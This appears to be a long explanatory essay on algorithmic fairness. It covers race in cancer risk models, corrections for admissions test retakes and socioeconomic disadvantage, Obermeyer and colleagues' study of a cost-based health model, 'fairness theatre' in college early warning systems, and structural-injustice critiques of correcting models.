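A reported family history raised a White participant's odds of cancer by 74% and made no detectable difference to a Black participant's. A model without race estimated a single increase of 26% for everyone. It underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants'. Zink and colleagues fitted a second model that included race and gave family history a separate weight for each group. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the Black share rose from 66.1% to 74.4%.

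The gain in accuracy was small. One common measure is the chance that a model ranks a random person who develops the disease above a random person who doesn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It rose from 0.606 to 0.613 overall and from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants. Even when a model's ranking accuracy barely improves, the people it ranks highest can change considerably.

Poor records probably explain only a little of that change. Among people who reported no family history, the second model gave Black participants 38% higher odds than White participants. If one in ten of those Black participants really had a family history, and it raised their odds by 80%, as the second model estimated for White participants, the group's average odds would rise by about 8%. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher odds to several causes, including differences in screening and access to care.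 The difference in how well family history predicts cancer remained after they controlled for education, income and insurance. But most of the rise in the Black share seems to come from a higher starting estimate for Black participants (a change to m in the formula), not from a better reading of family history.

A higher starting estimate helped Black participants here because high-risk patients are more likely to get screened. A lender that raised a group's estimated risk of default would instead refuse loans to members of that group.

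Khor and colleagues got more mixed results when they predicted whether cancer would return after surgery in 4,230 patients. Without race as an input, their model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones, and adding race largely fixed this. At a threshold of 5% risk, the model with race also missed fewer recurrences among Hispanic patients, 9.2% instead of 12.0%. But it gave more false alarms for every minority group, and its overall clinical benefit for Black patients, as they measured it, was slightly lower.

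They also tried giving every feature a separate weight for each group, the approach closest to Garg and colleagues' formula. Those models ranked patients less accurately than the model without race, and their predictions were especially poor for the smallest group, 490 Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. The formula requires knowing each group's noise, but a hospital has to estimate it and has the least data on the groups for which it most needs the estimate.

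### Correcting for unequal retakes

Richer students often sit an admissions test more than once and submit their best result. If luck on the college's test has a standard deviation of 10, the better of two attempts beats a single attempt by 5.6 points on average, even if the student learns nothing in between. This is also mean bias, but it inflates the scores of students who retake the test instead of depressing the scores of others.

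*Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) models students who choose how much to study and whether to retake a test with a maths and a verbal section. Studying and retaking both cost poorer students more. Some colleges use a student's best complete sitting, while others "superscore" by combining her best maths and verbal results, even from different days. Superscoring inflates scores more, because a student can keep a lucky score in one section and try again in the other. But it also helps students with little time, who can prepare for one section at a time and might otherwise not apply.

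Ling and colleagues propose three corrections to superscoring. If the college knows how many times a student sat the test, it can subtract the average gain from luck for that number of attempts. In the example, anyone who sat the test twice would lose 5.6 points. This seems a little harsh on a student who studied hard between attempts, because her second score would probably have been higher even without luck, and less of it is due to luck.

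A college that sees every score can instead use a weighted average of the best and worst. If the best score gets three quarters of the weight, a student keeps half of the expected gain from luck. The third correction adjusts scores separately for each wealth band, so that the college misses the same proportion of highly able students in every band.

A simulation of 10,000 applicants, based on College Board figures for 2025, admitted the top 5%. Under superscoring, 95.3% of students in the richest of five wealth bands retook the test, compared with 47.4% in the poorest.

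| Scoring rule | Highly able students missed in poorest band | Poorest band's share of class | Richest band's share of class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single sitting | 76% | 1.2% | 52.8% |
| Superscoring | 76% | 1.4% | 52.4% |
| Weighted average of best and worst | 64% | 1.8% | 52.6% |
| Deduction for number of attempts | 52% | 2.8% | 51.0% |
| Adjustment by wealth band | 16% | 6.0% | 46.4% |
| Selection on true ability | 0% | 5.0% | 46.4% |

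The poorest band contains only about 25 of the 500 ablest students, so the deduction for attempts keeps about six of them from being missed. Superscoring and single sittings also give almost the same results, although Ling and colleagues prove that superscoring widens the score gap between rich and poor students who differ only in the cost of retaking. In the simulation, the larger handicap seems to be that poorer students can't afford to prepare as much.

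That explains why the first two corrections achieve so little. They remove luck from the scores, but a student who had less time to study really does know less maths. Only the adjustment by wealth band makes up for this, by aiming for equal error rates instead of the best estimate of what each student knows. It also requires the college to know how many able students it is missing in each band. The simulation supplies that number, but a real college would have to find it some other way.

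### Fairness when the model is uncertain

"Bayesian fairness" has a similar name but addresses a different problem, a college's uncertainty about whether its decisions are fair. It doesn't change individual scores. *Bayesian Fairness* (Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) starts from a criterion called balance, which requires that the decision not depend on the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome. Among applicants who would graduate, for example, the college should admit the same share of group A as of group B. Checking this requires a model of who would graduate, and a college with limited data can't be sure which model is right.

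Suppose the college considers two models equally likely. Under the first, its admissions rule favours A's future graduates by ten percentage points, and under the second it favours B's by ten. If the college averages the two models and checks the result for balance, the rule can look fair even though it is ten points off under either model. Dimitrakakis and colleagues instead measure the size of the imbalance under each model and average those, which gives ten points. The college picks the rule that does best on a weighted combination of expected usefulness and expected imbalance.

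Their method allows some imbalance, because they prove that requiring balance under every possible model can leave the college with nothing better than a lottery that ignores applicants' records. This is possible even when each model on its own would permit a more useful rule. The method still makes decisions more random as uncertainty grows. They also prove that both ways of averaging come close to true balance once the data have narrowed the possibilities to models near the truth, so the choice of averaging method matters most when data are scarce.

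In tests on simulated data, their method was about as useful as averaging the models first and produced less imbalance. On the Florida court records, the two methods did equally well when only accuracy counted, and theirs did better as fairness was given more weight. When the decision-maker learned outcomes only for some people, as a bank learns about repayment only from its borrowers, their method did better even on accuracy alone. Neither method protects a college from a mistake that all its models share. If they all treat the biased test as accurate, averaging over them won't reveal the missing ten points.

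Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, show how uncertain a model's fairness can remain even after it is fitted to meet a target. They limit the influence of protected attributes on a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (no limit). In their simulations, a model whose best estimates met the limit exactly was still more likely than not to exceed it once they allowed for uncertainty in those estimates. It could sometimes exceed the limit by 50%.

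They therefore advise aiming below the limit, by a margin that depends on the data. They could distinguish models built to neighbouring targets using records on 20,800 law students, but with 5,855 defendants from the Florida data, the estimates for targets of 0.2 and 0.5 overlapped. Some combinations of race and sex included only two of those defendants. A college with as little data on some groups of applicants could adopt a strict fairness target and have no good way to tell whether it had met it.

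## Changing the target, the error measure or the threshold

The invented college can apply Bayes' rule perfectly to grades alone and still give group B 31% of the places, although the two groups are equally skilled. Someone who finds this unacceptable can ask the college to deliberately change how it decides. It could choose a different target, give some errors more weight than others, or set a different threshold for B.

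The first argument for changing the target, the error measure or the threshold openly is that the college has already chosen all three. It decided to look for skill, to treat missing a strong student from group B as no worse than missing one from group A, and to apply the same threshold to both groups. The data required none of these choices. The causal approach also involves value judgements, since someone has to decide which paths are unfair, but few applicants will ever see the graph. If a college publishes a rule that gives poor applicants five extra points, anyone can read it and dispute the number.

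Openly compensating people also helps where better measurement can't, as with the student whose school taught no calculus. Carey and Wu (2022) add in *The Fairness Field Guide* that the winner of one competition enters the next with better qualifications, so a college that ignores an early disadvantage helps enlarge it.

### Effort and circumstance

The usual moral basis for compensation is equality of opportunity. Its luck egalitarian version holds that people's prospects should depend on their choices rather than their circumstances. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) explains the distinction between brute luck, such as being born poor, and option luck, such as losing a bet. Luck egalitarians want to correct only for brute luck. Critics find this too harsh, because people who bring misfortune on themselves may still have a right to be helped.

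A college can't observe effort directly, and effort depends on circumstances. A student with a job after school, for example, has fewer hours to study. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) applies the economist John Roemer's solution to prediction models. The solution is to measure a person's effort "by his rank in the effort distribution of his type/circumstance", where a type is a group of people in the same circumstances. Nobody is responsible for the average of their type, so Roemer removes it from the comparison.

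Heidari and colleagues illustrate this with four job applicants. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. A simpler rule, which they derive from the philosopher John Rawls, gives Alice and Bob the same prospects because they have the same education. Under Roemer's rule, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, since each has the most education among applicants of their sex, and she may get a better job than Bob.

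In the college example, Roemer would treat a B student who scores 105 on the biased test as the equal of an A student who scores 115, because they have the same rank in their groups. The fairadapt software does the same, but its method relies on the assumption that the B student would have had the same rank if she had been in group A. Roemer makes no such claim and needs only the moral premise that she should not be held responsible for her group's average.

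The main objection is that effort and circumstance can't be cleanly separated. Carey and Wu's example is a wealthy student who works hard, partly because wealth makes it easier. Ranking her among other wealthy students deals with this, but only for the circumstances that somebody has listed. Some members of B had a tutor or a quiet room, and a high rank within B partly rewards those advantages. The college could divide B more finely, but each division leaves fewer people to compare, until each applicant is in a separate group and there is nobody to rank them against. Talent is also difficult to classify, because Rawls allows it to justify unequal positions even though nobody chooses to be talented. Roemer proposes that societies decide democratically which factors people should answer for, which seems sensible but implies that there is no objective line between effort and circumstance.

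*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) describes a further problem, that comparing people across types is like comparing apples and oranges. Ranks show who did best among people in similar circumstances, but not whether the best person in one type deserves a place more than the second-best person in another. Treating people with equal ranks as equally deserving solves this only if the types are equally deserving overall.

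A college might also object that it didn't cause the poor schooling. That would be a good answer to a demand for corrective justice, which concerns what a wrongdoer owes a victim (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023, *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*). It is a weaker answer to a demand for distributive justice, which concerns how to share a good among everyone with a claim to it. A college with scarce places has to allocate them whoever was at fault.

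### What the common fairness rules assume

Heidari and colleagues connect these moral views to the statistical rules that researchers use to check models for fairness. They start from the gap between what a person gets from a decision and what she deserves. In their account, a fair model gives equally deserving people the same prospects of gaining or losing from its errors, whatever their circumstances. Each rule follows from a different assumption about what people deserve.

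| Rule | What has to be equal across groups | What people deserve depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share selected | Nothing, since everyone deserves the same |
| Equalised odds | Share selected among people who would succeed, and among people who would fail | Their true outcome |
| Predictive value parity | Share who succeed among those selected, and among those rejected | The model's prediction |

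A weaker version of equalised odds requires only equal true positive rates, meaning that the model selects the same share of the people who would succeed in each group. Heidari and colleagues class equalised odds as a Rawlsian rule and predictive value parity as a luck egalitarian one. Letting a prediction determine what someone deserves is similar to how the law treats drunk drivers. It punishes them for the risk they took, although only some of them crash.

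These rules generally can't all hold at once when groups succeed at different rates. Heidari and colleagues find this less troubling than it may seem, because usually at most one of the moral assumptions behind the rules is acceptable in a given setting. They also warn that the true outcome may reflect past injustice. If poor students drop out because they run out of money, a college that selects equal shares of each group's future graduates does nothing for the students who would have graduated with a grant.

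Another way to compensate is to change the error measure. Take the bank from the earlier example, which lends whenever the chance of repayment is above one half. If it decides that refusing a good borrower from a disadvantaged group is twice as bad as lending to a defaulter, it should lend to members of that group whenever the chance is above one third. Changing the weight of a mistake for one group therefore amounts to changing that group's threshold. One advantage of starting with the weight is that the bank has to state how much worse it thinks the mistake is.

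Heidari and colleagues propose an error measure that doesn't require equal errors. Among models that are accurate enough, they pick the one that gives the worst-off group the highest average benefit. They tested this on crime predictions for 1,994 American communities, using invented formulas for how a prediction helps or harms a neighbourhood. A method designed to equalise errors soon did so, but it left the disadvantaged group with a much lower average benefit than their method did. Because the benefit formulas were invented, this result can show only that equalising errors might hurt the people it is supposed to help, not that it usually does.

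### Separate thresholds for the two groups

The invented college can illustrate the downside of a group-specific threshold. Suppose it has only grades and ranks applicants by its Bayesian estimates. Shrinkage pulls the estimates for B closer to the average than those for A. In the table below, "ablest" means a true skill above 112.8, which a tenth of each group has.

| The college chooses | Threshold for A and B | Share of A and B admitted | Share of the ablest admitted, A and B | Average skill of class |
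|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 107.7 for both | 13.8% and 6.2% | 57% and 23% | 110.8 |
| Equal shares of each group | 109.1 and 106.4 | 10% and 10% | 47% and 32% | 110.6 |
| Equal true positive rates | 110.3 and 105.7 | 7.2% and 12.8% | 38% and 38% | 110.1 |

Equal admission rates lower the class's average skill by about a quarter of a point. The college still admits about 40 of every 100 of the ablest applicants, as it did with one threshold, but more of them come from B. The drop is small because the change affects only applicants near the threshold. Students from A with estimates between 107.7 and 109.1 lose their places to students from B with estimates between 106.4 and 107.7.

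Those A students have a serious complaint, because the college's own best guess is that each of them is more skilled than the B student who replaced her. The college can reply that a single threshold admits 57% of A's ablest students and only 23% of B's, and that it can't tell which of the B students near the threshold it is underrating. This reply will persuade someone who thinks the groups should share the burden of poor information, but it doesn't make the college's guess about either student wrong.

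Equal true positive rates require a larger change, because the college has to admit more B students to admit the same share of the ablest students from each group. The rates are also equal only on average. At a skill of 130, an A student now gets in 83% of the time and a B student 66%, while B students just above 112.8 have better chances than equally skilled A students. The college would also admit about 10% of B's other applicants and 4% of A's, so it would fail the full equalised odds test. To pass, it would have to ignore some of what it knows about A students.

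The equal-shares rule would be much easier for a real college to apply, because the college only has to count applicants. To equalise true positive rates, it needs to know how many able students it rejected, and it rarely learns what happened to them.

### Extra points for socioeconomic disadvantage

Lowering B's threshold from 109.1 to 106.4 has the same effect as adding 2.7 points to every B student's estimate. Points are more flexible than separate thresholds, because a college can give more of them to people with greater disadvantages. Lee (2025), in *A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions*, proposes a rule of this kind based on each applicant's socioeconomic status:

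adjusted score = raw score + α × (0.5 − S).

S is the applicant's socioeconomic percentile, from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With α at 15, a student at the tenth percentile gains 6 points. The percentile has to come from the national population, because applicants to a selective university are richer than average and ranking them only against each other would misjudge who is disadvantaged.

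Lee wants to avoid taking a place from anyone, so the university first fills its regular places by raw score. It then creates extra places for applicants whose adjusted score reaches the raw score of the last regular student admitted. Applicants choose whether to disclose their circumstances, and only those who do can receive points.

Lee prefers individual measurements to regional quotas, which can fail to achieve their aim. South Korean universities have a "regional balance" track meant to widen the geographical mix of students. Between 2020 and 2024, however, the share of its places going to students from schools in the Seoul metropolitan area rose from 51.6% to 61.5%. Students admitted through the track did graduate with slightly higher average grades than regular students, 3.67 against 3.61.

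To test the rule, Lee simulated admissions with the mathematics scores of 6,377 Korean fifteen-year-olds from PISA 2022, an international test. The top tenth, 638 students, scored at least 666.62 and got the regular places. The adjustment then added 4, 6 or 9 students when α was 5, 10 or 15 respectively.

Lee concludes that high-achieving disadvantaged students just below the threshold are rare, and that cautious settings don't explain why so few were found. The simulation doesn't support the second claim. The largest possible adjustment was 7.5 points, whereas Lee puts the gap associated with one standard deviation of socioeconomic status at "several dozen score points". Tripling α more than doubled the number of extra students, and a much larger α would presumably have added many more. Lee also stresses that every extra student came from the poorer half and finished above the threshold.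 Both were bound to happen, since only the poorer half can gain points and nobody gets an extra place without reaching the threshold.

The rule's main strength is that it leaves only one number, α, to argue about. Lee calls the choice of α "explicitly political rather than technical" and proposes that an expert body publish simulations, the government set a budget, and each university choose a value within that budget. The extra places are harder to defend as a general solution. They mean that no regular student loses out, but somebody has to pay for them, and a college that can't expand must still choose between the A student and the B student near the cutoff. In some countries, the law also restricts what a college may take into account.

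### Predicting health instead of cost

Changing thresholds or adding extra points leaves the target unchanged. When the target is at fault, replacing it can greatly reduce disadvantage without treating anyone differently by group. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that hospitals use to find patients for a programme that gives people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The model predicted how much a patient's care would cost.

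Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The model did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of conditions, so cost understated Black patients' needs on average and was a target with mean bias. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including difficulty getting to a doctor, mistrust of the health system and discrimination.

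They then trained three models in the same way, again without race, but with different targets. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
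| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The programme enrolled only 1.3% of patients. If the hospital had filled it with the patients predicted to cost the most, 17.2% of them would have been Black, compared with 29.2% if it had chosen those predicted to have the most active chronic conditions. The actual share was 19.2%, because doctors reviewed many of the cases. Their judgement raised the share only slightly, since choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%.

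People often quote a larger number from the study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at that threshold were equally healthy. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted. A hospital doesn't know this when it selects patients, so the rise to 29.2% is a better guide to what changing the target could do.

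The company that made the model repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This is the easiest kind of change to justify, because the hospital already said it wanted to help people with complex needs. Cost was still a defensible target, since one purpose of the programme was to save money, and a hospital that cares mostly about savings loses something by switching, as the table shows. The new target also has a weakness. A chronic condition enters the record only after somebody diagnoses it, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor may look healthier than she is.

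### When a college can't alter the model

Changing the target requires control of the model or a vendor willing to help. Many colleges have neither and buy early warning systems that predict which students will struggle. Advisers contact the students the system flags. The college sees the predictions but can't change how the vendor produces them.

McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested what a college in this position can do. They used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, covering 2008 to 2023, and built a replica of the college's system because they couldn't experiment on the vendor's. The replica used information available at enrolment to predict whether a student would complete the programme in the time allowed. They then treated the replica as closed and applied six published fairness methods from outside, mostly to its predictions. They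 measured the results on 42,138 records they had set aside. They didn't apply a seventh method because it could handle only two groups at a time and even a single comparison would have taken months of computing.

The methods treat a prediction of success as the favourable result, as it is for a loan applicant. But an early warning system directs help to the students it predicts will fail. If it wrongly predicts that a struggling student will succeed, no adviser contacts her. Before any adjustment, the system missed 56% of struggling international students and 44% of struggling domestic ones.

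| Method | Gap the college wants to close | Size of gap, in percentage points | Struggling students missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip selected predictions to equalise true positive rates | Women and men who succeed and whom the system expected to succeed | 3.5 → 0.3 | Women 56% → 84%, men 41% → 73% |
| Relabel borderline cases | International and domestic students predicted to succeed | 16 → 21 | International 56% → 58%, domestic 44% → 38% |
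| Replace predictions using a second model | Same | 16 → 20 | International 56% → 77%, domestic 44% → 44% |
| Separate thresholds, aiming for 50% predicted to succeed | Same | 16 → 3 | International 56% → 9%, domestic 44% → 16% |

The two remaining methods, one that adjusts a single threshold and one that recalibrates the scores for each group, changed very little. The first row is the clearest example of what McConvey and colleagues call fairness theatre, in which the figures on a college's dashboard improve while students are no better off, or are worse off. The college could report almost identical true positive rates for women and men, but only because the model predicted that nearly everyone would succeed, which hid most of the struggling students from their advisers. The share of struggling students flagged, a more useful rate for a system like this, fell from 44% to 16% for women and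 from 59% to 27% for men.

The methods in the second and third rows widened the gap they were supposed to close. As McConvey and colleagues had implemented them, both methods treated the smallest group as disadvantaged, and so favoured international students, for whom the system already predicted success more often. When the researchers instead favoured the group with fewer predictions of success, relabelling borderline cases cut the gap to 8.6 points but raised the share of struggling domestic students whom the system missed from 44% to 50%. The other method made no changes.

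That second attempt shows that a college has to ask who gets the scarce resource before it decides which group a method should favour. Domestic students were "disadvantaged" only in that the system expected fewer of them to succeed, and correcting this took some of them off the advisers' lists.

McConvey and colleagues probably judge separate thresholds too harshly. The method flagged over half of all students, far more than advisers could contact, and the researchers conclude that it equalises harm. But they chose the target of predicting success for 50% of students. Before the adjustment, the system predicted success for about 82%. Separate thresholds aimed at that figure would have given the two groups similar rates of predicted success while leaving the advisers' workload about the same.

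The exact error rates come from the replica, and McConvey and colleagues don't expect them to hold for any vendor's system. The limits on the college are more general. It can move students on or off a list, but it can't find out why the model underrates a student, or change a target that counts transferring to another university or leaving for lack of money as failure. The researchers recommend that colleges negotiate contracts with regular audits and the right to retrain the model, but they note that audit rights have often achieved little when the vendor doesn't cooperate and the buyer lacks the expertise to use them.

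## The objection that correcting the model leaves the barriers in place

Suppose the invented college removes the bias from its test, allows for the noise in group B's grades and sets a threshold that everyone accepts. The B students who couldn't pay for the test still have no score. The schools that didn't teach calculus still don't, so next year's applicants from them will need the same correction. Some critics think that most of the injustice lies in these barriers, and that correcting the model is at best a small part of the remedy.

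The objection draws heavily on the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young describes Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer is converting her building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car, and then she can't pay the three months' rent that a landlord wants as a deposit. She may become homeless, though nobody she dealt with broke the law or treated her badly. Young calls an injustice structural when the ordinary workings of a society put large groups of people at constant risk of domination by others, or of lacking the means to develop and use their abilities. Even if a landlord scored Sandy's application with perfect accuracy and without regard to her sex, she would still have nowhere to live because she couldn't pay the deposit.

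*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) applies this idea to prediction models. Most fairness measures compare how much of some good each group receives. Kasirzadeh objects that even a fair distribution may matter little if the power relations behind it stay the same.

Another version of the objection concerns method. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) think that researchers usually imagine a fair world, measure how far a model's decisions depart from it, and adjust the model to close the gap. Philosophers call this ideal theory. Non-ideal theory starts from an actual complaint, looks for its cause and works out who can do something about it. This matters because the same gap can have different causes. In one test they describe, which used admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science, the model could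 not use applicants' gender but had to select women and men at equal rates. It therefore favoured applicants in subfields that women tend to choose, such as human-computer interaction. This closed the overall gap but penalised women who had applied to work on machine learning, where women were scarcest.

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, illustrates the objection with a hypothetical model that makes no mistakes. American courts use predictions of reoffending to help decide who stays in jail before trial. Green argues that discrimination has left many Black Americans in circumstances that make crime more likely, so such a model would still lead courts to jail a larger share of Black defendants. Fairness measures based on errors would not reveal a problem, because there would be no errors to measure.

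Green would act before and after the decision instead. For college admissions, this means funding schools more equally and making it easier to live comfortably without a degree, so that a rejection does less harm. For bail, it means reducing the conditions that lead to crime and jailing fewer people whatever their score. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no rise in reoffending. Green still considers the usual fairness checks on the model enough when a gap between groups doesn't reflect a social hierarchy and the decision doesn't deepen one.

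### When the test or the workplace is the barrier

The objection is easiest to see with disability. HR Magazine's *HR has an AI-powered disability problem* describes a hypothetical applicant who loses a job because a stammer made them run 15 seconds over a three-minute limit. The employer could add points to disabled applicants' scores, as the college did for group B. That worked for the college because the test lowered every B student's score by the same ten points. A time limit may greatly lower the score of someone who stammers but have no effect on someone who uses a wheelchair. If half of the disabled applicants lose ten points and the other half lose none, adding five points to each of their scores leaves the first half five points too low and the second half five points too high. Many applicants also don't disclose a disability, so the employer wouldn't know to adjust their scores.

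If the employer removes the time limit, it doesn't have to estimate how much the limit disadvantaged anyone or find out who is disabled. Buyl, Cociancig and colleagues (2022) argue in *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process* that disability needs a fundamentally different approach from other protected attributes, and the variety of disabilities is a good reason to agree.

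The workplace can be a barrier too. If an office has no lift, employees who use wheelchairs will probably leave sooner, and a model trained to predict who stays will give lower scores to applicants who use them. The prediction may be accurate. The employer could override it and hire these applicants, but they would still have to work in a building they can't get around.

The screening decision still matters. IHRB's *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment* (2026) describes a Californian lawsuit, Mobley v. Workday, whose plaintiff says that screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The complaint alleges that the tools unfairly filtered out people with mental health conditions. If that is true, some of those people could have done the work without any changes to the jobs, and a better screening tool would have helped them.

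### People without a score

The structural objection combines four claims that need different kinds of support. The first two, that a corrected score does nothing for people who have no score and that a correction can't supply evidence nobody recorded, are close to true by definition. The third, that the source of the disadvantage will go on producing it, rests partly on logic and partly on fact. The fourth, that a model certified as fair weakens the demand for reform, is an empirical claim about how people and institutions behave.

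The more people are missing from the records, the more their absence matters. Hyman estimates that about a third of the poor American students who could score as ready for college take neither admissions test. In medicine, people may enter the records late. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) examined about 54,000 breast screening records from an American hospital network. White women in the most deprived areas had their first screening more than three years later, on average, than White women in the least deprived areas, although the network used the same guideline everywhere. A model that reads mammograms more accurately cannot help a woman before her first screening.

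Tang and colleagues also simulated what earlier screening might achieve. When 10,000 women in a poor area had their first screening at the ages typical of that area, 1,367 of the screenings came early enough to help detect a cancer. At the ages typical of a rich area, the number was 1,461, about 7% more. The simulation was bound to show some improvement, because it counts a screening as early enough if it happens no later than the cancer, and screening people younger makes that more likely. The researchers don't claim to have shown what caused the delays.

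A decision rule can nevertheless affect who applies. *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2022) studied a ban on racial preferences that took effect in the state's public universities in 1998. After the ban, thousands of qualified students from under-represented minorities did not apply to the University of California, presumably because they thought they were less likely to get in, or less welcome. So a correction can influence people outside the pool if they hear about it and have the means to respond, but it doesn't help a student who would apply if they could get to a test centre.

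Missing evidence is harder to correct for. Suppose the college ranks applicants by its best Bayesian estimates, and nearly everyone has both grades and a test score. A B student with a skill of 130 has a 92% chance of a place. If she has no test score, and the college estimates her skill from her grades alone, she needs a grade of about 140 to get in, and her chance falls to 28%. The college could raise its estimate for every B student without a score, but this would help the weak ones as much as her. Zink and colleagues' cancer model had the same limit, because it couldn't identify which of the Black patients with no recorded family history really had one. To find out, someone would have to ask the patients again or check their relatives' records.

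### Whether the disadvantage comes back

Adding ten points to a student's score doesn't change the school she went to, so her younger brother will need the ten points as well. To that extent, the claim about future cohorts follows logically.

A correction by group can also target the source of disadvantage poorly. Tang and colleagues found that the median income of African American women in California was $38,000 a year in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. A college that reserves places for minority applicants may give those places to applicants from the richer areas. Non-minority applicants from poor areas went to the same bad schools as their minority neighbors and now compete for fewer open places.

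The factual part of the claim is that nothing the college does will alter the source. Heidari and Kleinberg (2021) give a reason to doubt this in *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*. In their model, a society gives out a limited number of opportunities, such as college places, in each generation. People who start out richer make better use of them, but a poor person who succeeds may raise her children's starting position. Heidari and Kleinberg find that a society seeking only the largest total benefit over many generations may still prefer a poor applicant to a slightly stronger rich one.

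Suppose a place is worth 10 to a rich applicant and 9 to a poor one. The rich applicant's children will grow up comfortably either way. If the place would also let the poor applicant's children grow up comfortably, and society values that at more than 1, the poor applicant should get it. Depending on the details of the model, this preference for poor applicants may be needed for only a few generations or indefinitely.

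This answers the objection only in part. It requires that a place change the later life of the person who gets it, and it does nothing for the children of those who don't get in. A college that admits a hundred more students from poor districts improves the prospects of a hundred families but leaves the schools in those districts unchanged.

Bleemer's study followed people who applied to the University of California between 1994 and 2002 and compared how the ban changed outcomes for under-represented minorities and for other applicants. Under the ban, minority applicants ended up at less selective universities, fewer of them earned degrees, and their average wages in their twenties and thirties fell, mainly because Hispanic applicants' wages fell. Some opponents of affirmative action had predicted that minority applicants would instead benefit from being better matched to their courses. Bleemer's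 other analyses suggest that minority students had gained more from the old policy than the white and Asian applicants who narrowly missed places had lost. These findings are strong evidence that admissions decisions affect people's later incomes, but the study didn't follow the applicants' children, so the effect on the next generation remains an inference.

Preferences can also make the disadvantage last longer. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, model workers who decide whether to acquire a skill, and employers who see only a noisy signal of it. Even if two groups start out equally able, employers who believe that few members of one group are skilled will demand a stronger signal from that group. Its members then gain less from acquiring the skill, so fewer do, and the employers' belief becomes correct.

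Requiring employers to promote both groups at the same rate might break this cycle or prolong it. Suppose workers with the skill average 110 on a test, workers without it average 100, and scores within each group vary by luck with a standard deviation of 10.

| Score the employer requires | Chance of promotion with the skill | Chance without it | Gain from acquiring the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 7% | 1% | 6 points |
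| 105 | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| 85 | 99% | 93% | 6 points |

Lowering the requirement from 125 to 105 gives workers a much better reason to acquire the skill. Lowering it to 85 removes that reason, because almost everyone gets promoted regardless. Employers will then go on believing, correctly, that fewer members of the group are skilled, and the preference can never end. Coate and Loury prove that this outcome is possible, not that it is common. Their argument applies to lower thresholds, not to every correction. When the college adds ten points to a test that reads ten points too low, a student from B faces the same standard as everyone else and has as much reason to study as a student from A with the same evidence in her file.

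### Whether a fair model weakens the demand for reform

Fazelpour and Lipton argue that companies can use fairness measures as "a shield against criticism". Their example is Pymetrics, a hiring firm that called its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on one measure, equal selection rates. Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, similarly worry that a firm that hands its diversity work to a hiring tool may neglect the problems in its own organisation.

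Companies that sell hiring tools advertise that they have passed bias audits, but in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its tool predicts how well people do the job. Journalists who tested one system that rates video interviews found that digitally adding a bookshelf behind the candidate raised the score considerably. Such a tool could still pass a bias audit, because choosing candidates by coin flip would also select equal shares of every group.

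These examples show that firms use claims of fairness as advertising, but not that anyone would have pushed harder for better hiring without the audits. McConvey and colleagues come closer with their early warning system, where some adjustments improved the college's fairness figures while advisers missed more struggling students. But they studied the predictions, not the college's managers, so they can't tell whether better figures would have made anyone less interested in tutoring or grants. Narayanan, who is sympathetic to the critics, concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements forestall larger ones.

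This claim is hard to test, but it can be done. Researchers could tell a random half of a survey's respondents that a college's admissions model had passed a fairness audit, then ask everyone how much the state should spend on poor schools. They could also compare what colleges spend on outreach before and after an audit. Either result would be better evidence than more examples of boastful marketing.

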